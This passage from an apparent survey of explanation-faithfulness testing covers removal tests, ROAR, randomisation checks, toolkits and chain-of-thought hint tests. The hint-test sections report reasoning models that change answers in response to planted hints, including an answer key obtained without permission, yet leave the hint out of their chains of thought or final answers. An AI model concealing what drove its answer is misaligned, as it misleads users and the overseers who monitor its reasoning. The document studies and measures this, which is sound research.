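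That conclusion is too general for the evidence. The transformer's accuracy fell by nearly eight points, and both networks were much smaller than current language models. It is also easier to tell a good explanation from a noisy copy of itself than to separate two real methods of similar quality. The more useful result is that anyone can check whether a model stays accurate when words are masked at random. The check should mask the same proportions of words as the removal test, because a model that stays accurate without 10% of the words may not do so without half of them, let alone 99%.

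Some ways of removing a word distort the input less than others. A tester can delete the word, replace it with a mask token or zeros, block the model's attention to it, or average over plausible substitutes. Hase and colleagues compared five such options and found that the choice mattered, but much less than how they trained the model.

### Remedies and their costs

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). The tester computes highlights for every training and test example, removes the top-scored parts from all of them, and trains a new model from scratch on what remains. If the new model is much less accurate, the removed parts probably carried information that the original used. The tester repeats this for each explanation method and each cut-off, training five models each time because results vary. Hooker and colleagues needed 540 altered image datasets.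 They found that gradients, integrated gradients and one other basic method were no better than random at finding the important pixels.

Besides requiring a lot of computation, ROAR tests a new model instead of the one somebody wanted to explain. It also scores a method over a whole dataset, so it cannot assess a single explanation. Accuracy may stay level if the remaining text repeats the information that the tester removed. Zheng and colleagues also describe a leak in which the pattern of gaps reveals the answer. If a method always highlights the last word of positive reviews and the first word of negative ones, a new model can learn the label from the position of the gap. Accuracy then stays high, and the method appears to have found nothing important. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a bias towards blurry highlights. That finding is about images, but it is another reason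 not to treat ROAR's results as the correct answers when judging tests that need less computation.

Another approach is to train the model on masked text before explaining it. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training example, with most of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. Because the training data then includes texts with gaps, the tester can score individual explanations of the same model people will use. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applied a similar method to RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in masked words, and found no loss of performance on 16 datasets. It also used a statistical test to check that masked inputs were no longer out of distribution.

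Training the model on masked text is the best option for a developer who controls the training, because it takes little extra work and the model being explained is the one that is deployed. An auditor who receives a finished model cannot use this method. Training on masked text also produces a somewhat different model, which may rely on different words, so the results do not carry over to a model trained without masking.

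Zheng and colleagues' method, F-Fidelity, works with an existing model. The tester makes a copy and trains it a little further on texts with up to 10% of the words masked at random. The test then masks a random part of the highlighted words, never more than 10% of the text, and repeats this 50 times. In a 40-word review with 10 highlighted words, the default setting would mask five of them, but the 10% limit allows only four, so each repetition masks four of the ten. The score is the average loss of accuracy. Because the masks used in training are random and do not depend on any explanation, one copy can be used to test every explanation method, and the positions of the masked words do not reveal the correct label.

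F-Fidelity made a large difference on images. In one test, Zheng and colleagues measured how well each score recovered the known order of good and noisy explanations, where a correlation of −1 is perfect. Plain removal scored 0.81 and ROAR 0.99, so both ranked the noisier explanations higher. F-Fidelity scored −0.60. On text, it added little to the plain score. One weakness is that it tests a further-trained copy of the model instead of the original, and the two agree less as the extra training uses more masking. Because it removes so few words, it can also miss evidence that the text repeats.

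### Comparing different models

Removal scores are also unreliable for claiming that one model is easier to explain than another, because the best possible score depends on the model. Edin and colleagues demonstrate this with two simple models that each compute a weighted sum of four features, all with the value 1. The first model's weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Removing the features one by one in that order lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's weights are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so the output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher on comprehensiveness because its model relies on fewer features.

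Redundancy has a similar effect. Suppose a model labels a review "negative" if it contains "dull" or "boring", and the review contains both. Deleting just one of them doesn't change the label, so even a perfect ranking scores nothing for the first deletion.

With real language models on short reviews, the highest achievable score was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score between the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the words could produce:

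normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

If the lowest possible score is 0, rescaling changes a score of 0.25 to 0.83 for the first model and 0.31 for the second. Rescaling often changed which model seemed to have more faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the ranking of methods within one model. It is therefore needed when comparing models, but largely unnecessary when choosing between methods such as LIME and SHAP for a single model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared models without rescaling.

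Searching for the best ordering takes a lot of computing time. A ten-word sentence has 3.6 million possible orderings, so for longer texts the search keeps only the most promising ones. A text of 100 words or word pieces took about a minute on a powerful graphics processor, and one of 512 took about ten minutes. One news dataset needed a search that kept 200 times as many orderings. Rescaling does not solve the out-of-distribution problem either. The search runs the model on thousands of damaged texts, and the ordering with the highest score may simply be the one that damages the text most.

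### Scrambling the model

Removal tests change the text but not the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes a randomisation check that changes the model instead, by replacing its weights with random numbers. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so if the highlights stay the same after this change, they cannot describe what the network learned.

For a text classifier, the tester computes word scores for a set of texts, scrambles the model's weights, and computes the scores again for the same labels. A rank correlation then measures how similarly the two sets of scores order the words. The explanation method fails if the correlation is near 1 and passes if it is near 0. The tester can scramble the whole network at once, scramble it cumulatively layer by layer, or scramble a single layer at a time to see which layers affect the highlights. A second version of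 the test trains a new model on the same texts with shuffled labels, so there is nothing real to learn, and compares its highlights with the original model's.

Some well-known methods failed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) summarises the finding that guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it computes gradients, produced highlights that did not depend on the model's weights or training data, even though it had done well on other metrics. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the work and found that, on images, the highlights from every method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified changed when the weights were scrambled.

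A method may fail the check partly because of the test data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures because it highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and produced different highlights for the scrambled network. If a picture contains only one object, any method is likely to highlight it, whatever the network has learned. Short texts may pose the same problem, since a sentence with a single striking adjective has few other words to highlight. A tester could join a sentence that determines the label to an irrelevant one and then run the check.

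Passing this check is weak evidence. A method that turned the model's weights into meaningless noise would pass easily, because new weights would produce new noise. The check can rule out a bad method with little effort, but it cannot show that the remaining methods are faithful.

### What toolkits compute

Several free software packages now run these tests. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) introduced one for text classifiers that produces highlights with eight methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. Its "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency randomly erase some of the numbers that encode each word, rather than deleting whole words. Soft comprehensiveness erases more from words with high scores, and soft sufficiency erases more from words with low scores. This makes the input less unnatural, although the model still never saw partly erased words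 in training.

EvalxNLP also plots two curves of the model's performance as the top-scored words are removed, and a steeper fall counts as a better explanation. Other measures cover how much the top-scored words overlap with the words that people mark, and how concentrated the scores are. EvalxNLP does not include a randomisation check, even though guided backpropagation is one of its eight explanation methods.

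Dhaini and colleagues compared EvalxNLP with other packages as they stood in 2025:

| Toolkit | Highlights | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| EvalxNLP | Eight methods, for classifiers | Soft comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two removal curves, overlap with human marks, concentration |
| ferret | Five methods, for language models | Six measures, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency by deletion |
| Captum | 22 methods, for many kinds of model | Two measures: how well the scores predict changes in the output, and how stable they are |
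| Inseq | Methods for models that generate text | None built in |
| Quantus | Methods for several kinds of data | General measures, none specific to text |

Edin and colleagues released a separate package for normalised scores.

Toolkits make it easy to produce a table of scores, but the table still needs careful reading. In Dhaini and colleagues' demonstration on film reviews, DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, came seventh of eight on soft comprehensiveness and sixth on soft sufficiency, and it led on only one of the two curves. Plain gradients came first on both soft scores and last on the curve that DeepLIFT led. Dhaini and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as the most faithful method overall, particularly on the soft scores, but these results do not support that. Anyone who reports a single winner from such a table has in effect chosen a metric, and should say which one and why.

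### Large generative models

Researchers developed these tests for classifiers with a short list of labels. A generative model produces an answer of many words, so the tester must first decide what to measure. Testers usually keep the original answer fixed and compute the probability the model assigns to it, by multiplying the probabilities of its successive word pieces. The formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency still work with this probability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several recent methods that produce highlights for generative models.

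A harder problem is that the model may be able to answer without the text. Suppose someone gives it a passage about Mount Fuji and asks which country the mountain is in. Deleting "Japan" from the passage will barely change the answer, because the model learned the fact in training. Every explanation then has a comprehensiveness close to zero, and small differences between methods are meaningless. Removal tests also can't distinguish a model that never used the passage from one that used it at first and relied on its training only after the word was deleted.

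Sun tested whether highlights could show when a language model had used the documents it received. Highlights that scored well on faithfulness did not necessarily show this well. The thesis therefore treats comprehensiveness and sufficiency as specific diagnostic tests to be read alongside others, not as a general measure of faithfulness.

A tester can reduce the problem by first asking each question without the passage. If the model gives the same answer, that example is of little use for testing highlights in the passage, and the tester should report it separately. The tester can also alter the passage to place Mount Fuji in Norway. If the model now answers "Norway", it must have used the passage, and a faithful explanation should highlight that word. But this test is less realistic, since a model may treat ordinary passages differently from ones that contradict what it learned.

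The remedies for damaged text are also harder to apply. ROAR requires retraining the model from scratch for every explanation method, which is impractical for a large language model. Fine-tuning on masked text is possible for models whose weights are public, but the explanations then describe the fine-tuned version. Many generative models have no mask token, so the tester has to choose a substitute. Edin and colleagues used the end-of-text symbol for GPT-2, an early generative model. If a company offers its model only through a paid service, the tester cannot scramble the weights and may not see any probabilities, but can still run each altered text many times and count how often the answer changes. Replacing the highlighted words with fluent alternatives avoids gaps in the sentence, but the result depends on which alternatives the tester chose.

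## Testing whether a written explanation is true of the model

A removal test needs a score for every word of the input, which a written explanation does not provide. If the explanation for a negative label is that the film disappoints, but the word "disappoints" is not in the review, the tester has nothing to delete. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* that tests for word highlights depend on a match between the explanation and parts of the input. Reading the explanation closely cannot replace a test, because people often find a model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

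Atanasova and colleagues came close to a sufficiency test by building a new input out of the explanation. In one case, a model judged that a sentence about people having a chat neither followed from nor contradicted a sentence about people talking. It explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. The researchers gave it the pair "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", and it answered that the second followed from the first. They counted the original explanation as unfaithful because the input built from it led to a different answer. The method worked for fewer than half of the sentence pairs, since it relies on explanations that fit fixed templates, and they could not apply it to a set of commonsense questions. Most tests instead change the input or the explanation and compare the model's behavior before and after.

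### Inserting a word

The main test in the same paper inserts a word that changes the model's answer, then checks whether the new explanation mentions that word. In one example, the first sentence described a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, and the second was "A tall person in a suit". The model answered that the second sentence might or might not be true, and explained, "Not all men are tall." When the testers changed the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model correctly answered that the sentences contradicted each other, since the man's suit is black. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

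The explanation fails if the answer changes and the explanation contains neither the inserted words nor a paraphrase of them. Atanasova and colleagues found insertions in two ways. They put random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, and they trained a second model to propose words likely to change the answer. On the commonsense questions, one of their four model set-ups changed its answer on 67.45% of items, and the explanation left out the inserted words in 87.54% of those cases, for a failure rate of 59% over all the questions. The worst rate on sentence pairs was 37%. The models were small ones from 2023, so these figures are out of date.

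The 59% is the share of questions for which a search through up to 32 insertions found at least one failure, not the share of explanations that are unfaithful. A longer search would probably raise the figure. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 20 insertions per item, written by a GPT model to keep the sentences coherent, so its rates are not comparable with the earlier ones.

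An inserted word may also change the answer indirectly, by altering how the model treats the rest of the sentence. Atanasova and colleagues assumed this is rare but did not check. Some of their insertions also produced odd text, such as "a semi-formal drummer". Passing the test is also weak evidence, because a model that copied the whole input into every explanation would always pass.

### Planting a hint

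A tester can add a hint that points to a particular answer instead of adding a single word. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They biased prompts towards certain answers, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought rarely mentioned the bias. In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the approach to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

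The largest recent test is by Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, who used 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. The following case is invented, but the steps are Young's:

1. The tester gives the model a chemistry question with four options and no hint. The model answers B.
2. The tester picks a wrong option at random, here C, and adds a sentence saying that a Stanford professor of chemistry believes the answer is C.
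3. The model now answers C. The case counts as influenced, because the answer changed and matches the hint. If the model had stayed with B or moved to D, the tester would discard the case.
4. The tester reads the new chain of thought. It works through an equilibrium calculation, arrives at C and never mentions the professor, so it scores 0. A chain that gave the professor's opinion as a reason would score 1.

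The score for a model is

faithfulness rate = influenced cases in which the chain acknowledges the hint / all influenced cases

Suppose the tester does this with 100 questions, the model's answer changes to the hinted option on 40, and the chain acknowledges the hint in 22 of those. The rate is 22/40, or 55%. The other 60 questions do not affect the rate.

Young used 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint. The five kinds that add text to the prompt influenced the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. The sixth kind reordered the options so that the hinted answer always came first, and it influenced only 186 answers.

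These rates are higher than those from 2025, but they do not show that models have improved. Young measured a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues measured 39%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The rate also depends on which text the tester reads. In a rougher keyword count, Young found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, though a short answer to a multiple-choice question has little room for reasons. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

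A high score applies only to the hints the tester planted. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model could therefore score well on one set of hints and still leave out most of what influences it in ordinary use.

### Deciding whether a chain acknowledges the hint

Step 4 is harder than it looks because a chain can mention the hint but present the answer as the result of independent work, as in "The professor suggested C. After careful analysis, I also arrive at C." A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), compares three automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 cases. A search for set phrases gave an overall faithfulness rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases the search had missed raised the rate to 82.6%. The rate was 69.7%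 when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

The overall figures hide much larger differences for some hints:

| Hint | Influenced cases | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor believes the answer is C | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose C in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data attached to the question lists C as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
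| The automatic grader expects C | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission, and it says C | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the phrase search and panel, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4. Young considers both readings defensible and recommends reporting the range.

The better reading depends on the purpose. Any mention of the professor is a useful warning to someone monitoring a model, but the stricter reading is better for judging whether the chain gives a true account of the answer. The test includes only cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option, so a chain that describes reaching that option independently is probably wrong about what caused the answer.

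None of the three classifiers had human judgments to compare with, and automatic judges can be poor at this task. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, checked their automatic judge by hand. It agreed with them on 80% of cases, but only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the chains that did. A judge can make such errors and still reach high agreement when most chains don't mention the hint.

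### Damaging a chain of thought

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues changed the chain of thought but kept the question the same. If the answer depends on the written steps, damaging those steps should affect the answer.

| Change to the chain | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|
| Cut it off early | The answer stays the same, so the later steps were not needed |
| Add a mistake to one step | The answer stays the same, so the model did not use that step |
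| Reword it without changing its meaning | The answer changes, so it depended on something other than the stated reasons |
| Replace it with dots | The answer stays the same, so the model did not need the chain |

They found that the effect varied greatly between tasks and, according to Mohammadi and colleagues, that larger models' reasoning was less faithful. The second result is ambiguous because a larger model can answer more questions without writing anything down. For the earlier triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, a capable model may answer 30 cm even if dots replace its chain of thought. The chain then fails the test, although it may describe the calculation correctly.

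A changed answer is easier to interpret because it shows that the model used the text, but it does not show that the text is complete. If a professor's hint leads a model to write a one-sided argument for C, and the model then answers C because of that argument, the chain passes the dots test without mentioning the professor. Damaged chains also raise the out-of-distribution problem, because a model has rarely had to continue from a row of dots. The method works only for reasoning that comes before the answer, since an explanation written afterwards cannot have influenced the answer.

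A more recent variant, which Zaman and Srivastava also use, changes the model instead of the text. The tester trains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time, then has it answer without a chain and checks whether the answer has changed. The chain passes if forgetting at least one step changes the answer. This comes closer to testing what the model has learned, but it requires access to the weights, and a chain can pass even if only one of its steps is relevant.

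### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) proposes CC-SHAP, a measure that needs no planted hint and no judge to read the explanation. It uses SHAP, the method described earlier for scoring input words, to find how much each input word contributed to the answer and how much to the explanation. If the answer and the explanation depend on different input words, the explanation is suspect.

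For example, suppose a classifier labels a review "negative", and "dull", "not" and "acting" contribute to that answer in the proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their contributions to the explanation are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. One way to compare the two lists is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions are identical:

(0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7) / (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.18 / 0.54 = 0.33

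(The denominator is this simple only because both lists contain the same three numbers.) The score is low because the answer depended mainly on "dull", while the explanation depended mainly on "acting".

This gives a graded score instead of a pass or fail, and it applies to explanations written before or after the answer. But it compares which parts of the input influenced the answer and the explanation, not what the explanation states. The explanation "The reviewer calls the film dull, which is praise" could score very well for a negative label, because "dull" drove both outputs. The measure also inherits SHAP's weaknesses and requires running the model many times for each explanation.

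### Two metrics that disagree half the time

If these tests measured the same property, the same explanations would tend to pass or fail all of them. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, August 2026) compared two recent metrics on self-explanations from four models. One of its six datasets was ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with five options each.

The first metric comes from a framework called LExT and averages three scores between 0 and 1:

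- The model writes at least five questions based on the explanation, then judges how many of them the explanation answers.
- The model rewrites the explanation to support another option. The score is 1 if its answer changes when it reads the new version, and 0 if not.
- The model names the five words that mattered most, and the tester blanks them out. If the model still gives an answer, the score is 0. If it responds that it has too little information, the tester blanks out the words one at a time, and the score is the share of times it responds that way again.

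An explanation with scores of 0.8, 1 and 0.4 would get their mean, 0.73. LExT has no natural pass mark, so Dhaini and colleagues called an explanation faithful if its score reached the 75th percentile for that model and dataset.

The other metric is a single edit test, in which the model makes the smallest edit to its explanation that would support a different option. The model then answers the question again in a new session that includes the edited explanation. The original explanation counts as faithful only if the model now picks that other option.

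The LExT metric and the edit test gave opposite results on 48.3% of the ECQA explanations, averaged over the four models. The rate ranged from 35.8% for Mistral-7B to 54.2% for Llama-3.3-70B. Across all six datasets it was 50.4%, about as often as two coin tosses would differ. This much disagreement is surprising because one of LExT's three parts is almost the same as the edit test.

Some of the disagreement comes from the pass mark, which was meant to select the top quarter of explanations. On average, 104 of the 310 ECQA explanations passed LExT and failed the edit test. That is a third of the total, even before counting those that passed both, so many scores must have tied at the cut-off. A different cut-off would change the 48.3% rate of disagreement, but the result does show that a developer who used one metric to select "faithful" explanations would have made a very different selection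 with the other.

A more basic weakness of both metrics is that they mostly measure whether a model follows an explanation it is given. A model that followed any text would pass the edit test every time, even if its original explanation had nothing to do with its original answer.

### Unstable answers and ignored inputs

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the existing tests do not suit large language models, for three reasons. The models can give different answers and explanations for the same input on different runs. Small changes in wording that preserve the meaning can alter an answer, and sometimes removing a comma is enough. A model may also answer from what it learned in training instead of using the input.

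The first two objections are serious for the insertion and hint tests, because in both tests a changed answer counts as an effect of whatever the tester added. Suppose an inserted word changes the answer on 20 questions out of 100. If rerunning the unchanged questions alters 4 answers, and adding an irrelevant comma alters 6, then perhaps 6 of the 20 changes had nothing to do with the word's meaning. In those cases, it was correct for the explanation to omit the word.

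A tester can measure this with controls. Running every version several times shows how much answers vary by chance, and making a few edits that don't change the meaning shows how much they vary with wording. Young used settings that make a model's output as repeatable as possible, which reduces chance variation but not variation from wording. The tester should also ask for an explanation in every run, since Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the request itself can affect the answer. With these controls, the tests are still worth running despite the first two objections.

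The third objection matters less for hint tests, because they count only cases where the answer changed to the hinted option. Unless the change was due to chance, the model must have used the hint. The objection matters more when a tester removes words and the answer stays the same. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that this can be evidence against an explanation that gave the removed words as its reason. That inference holds only if nothing else in the input supports the answer. In a review that contains both "dull" and "boring", for example, either word could still support the answer after the other is removed.

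They also warn that a model may refuse to answer an unnatural input, or respond to hidden patterns in text that another language model wrote. Pairs of real examples that differ in a few details avoid much of this, but they are hard to find for free-form text.

### When hints stop working

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* raises a different problem with hint tests, which can score an explanation only when a bad hint changes the answer. As models improve and stop following bad hints, testers will have fewer cases to score. The paper calls this a vanishing signal and quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which acknowledges that the company had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning is faithful. As an alternative to hint tests, the paper proposes a normalised version of the simulatability gain defined earlier.

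Hints still influenced the models with public weights that Young tested in early 2026, changing between 20% and 45% of a model's answers on average. High accuracy did not reliably prevent this. DeepSeek-R1 answered 87% of the questions correctly without hints, yet hints changed 41% of its answers, the second-highest rate of the 12 models. However, those hints were unusually blunt, and stronger models have appeared since. The less often a hint works, the more the score depends on a few unusual questions, probably ones the model was unsure about. Testers should therefore always report the number of influenced cases next to the score, since a score of 90% from ten cases is weak evidence.

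### Whether an unmentioned hint makes the reasoning false

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because the steps it does include may still be real causes of the answer. They support this with three experiments, mostly on small models.

They first took chains that had failed the hint test and replaced them with dots. In many settings the answer changed for more than 20% of these chains, and in one for 60%. The model had evidently used the text, even though the text did not mention the hint.

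Next, they generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. For one model with the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% at k = 16. They take the rise as a sign that the model could report the hint and often left it out for brevity. But the chance of at least one mention rises with k whenever a mention is possible. If each response independently had a 10% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance for 16 responses would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. A user normally sees only one response, which at that rate would not mention the professor 90% of the time. For two less conversational hints, extra responses made little difference in the small models.

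The third experiment is the most convincing. Zaman and Srivastava separated two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. To measure the direct route, they added the hint to the question but kept the chain that the model had written without it. To measure the route through the chain, they removed the hint from the question and supplied the chain that the model had written with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

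direct effect = p(question with hint, original chain) − p(question without hint, original chain)

effect through the chain = p(question without hint, hinted chain) − p(question without hint, original chain)

With the professor hint, the effect through the chain was above zero for every small model and dataset, although none of these chains mentioned the hint. The hint had therefore changed the reasoning, which in turn changed the answer, so the chains were not just explanations added after the model had settled on an answer.

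This refutes the claim that a chain which omits a hint must have no effect on the answer. But a reader who sees a calculation leading to C will think the chemistry produced the answer, when the professor's opinion produced the calculation. That explanation still fails the standard of Barez and colleagues, which requires a chain to disclose every critical cause. An auditor looking for undisclosed influences should treat the omission as a failure, whatever the other steps contributed, though a developer looking for the step where a calculation went wrong may still find the chain useful. The hint test measures how often a model discloses one known influence, and a report of its results should describe them that way instead of calling the whole explanation faithful or unfaithful.

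## Choosing a metric and checking that it works

Accepted metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The highlights on "dull" and "not" showed this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and two metrics for written explanations disagreed on about 48% of cases. In an example from *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022), four methods highlighted words in the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". One of them, word omission, scores each word by deleting it alone. Sufficiency ranked word omission first and LIME last. Another metric, which measures what share of the top words a tester must delete before the label changes, ranked LIME first and word omission last.

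Shanklin and colleagues construct an example in which a different explanation scores best on each of three metrics, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity treats an explanation's importance values as predictions. If a feature has the value 12, removing it should lower the model's score by 12, and infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions. The input in the example has four features and a model score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the two features with the highest importance values.

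| Values the explanation gives the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation with the values 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but it comes last on the other two metrics. The model's score falls from 20 to 1 when its input contains only the explanation's top two features. The choice of metric therefore needs a reason.

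### Three choices in every metric

Shanklin and colleagues write faithfulness metrics for highlights and importance values in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

faithfulness of e = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω) ], over comparisons ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, and each comparison ω sets the original input against an altered one. The metric's designer chooses ν, which determines the alterations; ℓ, which determines what counts as a favourable response from the model; and 𝒜, which combines the results into one number. Comprehensiveness compares the original text only with the text without its highlighted words, so there is nothing to combine, and a large fall in the score counts as favourable. Averaging over several cut-offs changes only the comparisons. The faithfulness correlation metric removes random sets of features, all of the same size, and calculates how closely the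 falls in the score follow the total importance of the removed features.

They rewrite eight metrics in this form and sort them by the claim about the model that each one tests:

| Claim | Metrics that test it | A reader who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The importance values predict how much the output changes | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation | A developer comparing how much two words mattered |
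| The output depends on the highlighted features | Comprehensiveness, the perturbation curve, and a version that adds noise to the top features | Someone contesting a decision |
| The highlighted features are enough, or the others make no difference | Sufficiency, a curve that restores the top features one by one, and a version that adds noise to the other features | An editor who reads only the highlights |

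(The readers in the last column are illustrations.) Shanklin and colleagues therefore consider faithfulness an incomplete requirement until someone picks a claim. They look to the setting for reasons to pick a particular one: the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves.

The formula covers only tests that run one fixed model on altered inputs, so it excludes ROAR, which retrains the model, and the randomisation check, which scrambles its weights. Shanklin and colleagues did not apply the formula to written explanations either.

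### Notices of refused credit

Their case study is a legal requirement in the United States. A creditor that refuses someone credit must send them a notice giving the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of the rule, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored, and the creditor may not leave out any principal reason. The rule therefore requires faithfulness but doesn't name a metric for it. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve or correct an error in their records.

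Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision, and the bank later applied for a patent. It works as follows:

1. Group related data into factors. For example, several measures of credit history become one factor.
2. Choose a reference profile, which describes an applicant whom the model would approve.
3. Switch the factors from the reference values to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order. Average the change that each factor makes to the predicted risk of default. This average is the factor's Shapley value.
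4. List the factors with the largest averages in the notice.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure selects the notice with the highest score on a variant of faithfulness correlation. They use this result to examine two hidden choices in the procedure, the reference profile and the treatment of factors that act together.

A notice explains why the creditor refused an application instead of approving it, so the natural reference is someone who only just qualified. That comparison also shows applicants what they would need to change. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but the researchers' illustration uses a profile at a favourable 75th percentile on every measure. An applicant might then learn how they differ from an excellent borrower, even on factors where they already meet the standard. The regulations support a borderline reference less strongly than the purpose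 of the notice does, because the official interpretation accepts the average among all applicants as well as the average among those at or slightly above the passing score.

How to treat factors that act together is still an open question. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the risk score only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

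| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if the applicant corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, because the Shapley value gives each of them half of their joint effect of 4. But correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

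Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also overlook factors that matter. Suppose the model adds a penalty of 4 if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting just one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking attributes none of it to either factor. The regulations do not settle which ranking to use, since a creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender could at least compute both rankings and examine the applicants for whom they produce different notices. Shanklin and colleagues leave the other choices for later work, including whether a correlation is the right way to combine the comparisons.

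### Real highlights against random ones

A metric may test the right claim and still measure it badly. To find out, a tester needs pairs of explanations in which one is known to be better. Chan and colleagues used random importance scores as the worse explanation of each pair, and scores from LIME, word omission, gradients or integrated gradients as the better one. They then counted how often a metric gave the real explanation the better score:

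diagnosticity = pairs in which the real explanation scores better / all pairs

They tested six metrics on three text datasets and two kinds of classifier, BERT and a smaller convolutional network (CNN), with 8,000 pairs for each combination.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Average model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
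| Monotonicity (does the probability rise in line with importance as words are added back?) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation between a word's importance and the fall in probability without it | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words to delete before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

A metric that scored explanations at random would get 50%. The last metric gets only 8.1% because most pairs tie, and a tie counts against the metric. Ties are common because it gives only a pass or a fail, and deleting one word rarely changes a label. The low figure therefore does not mean that the metric usually scores random highlights higher.

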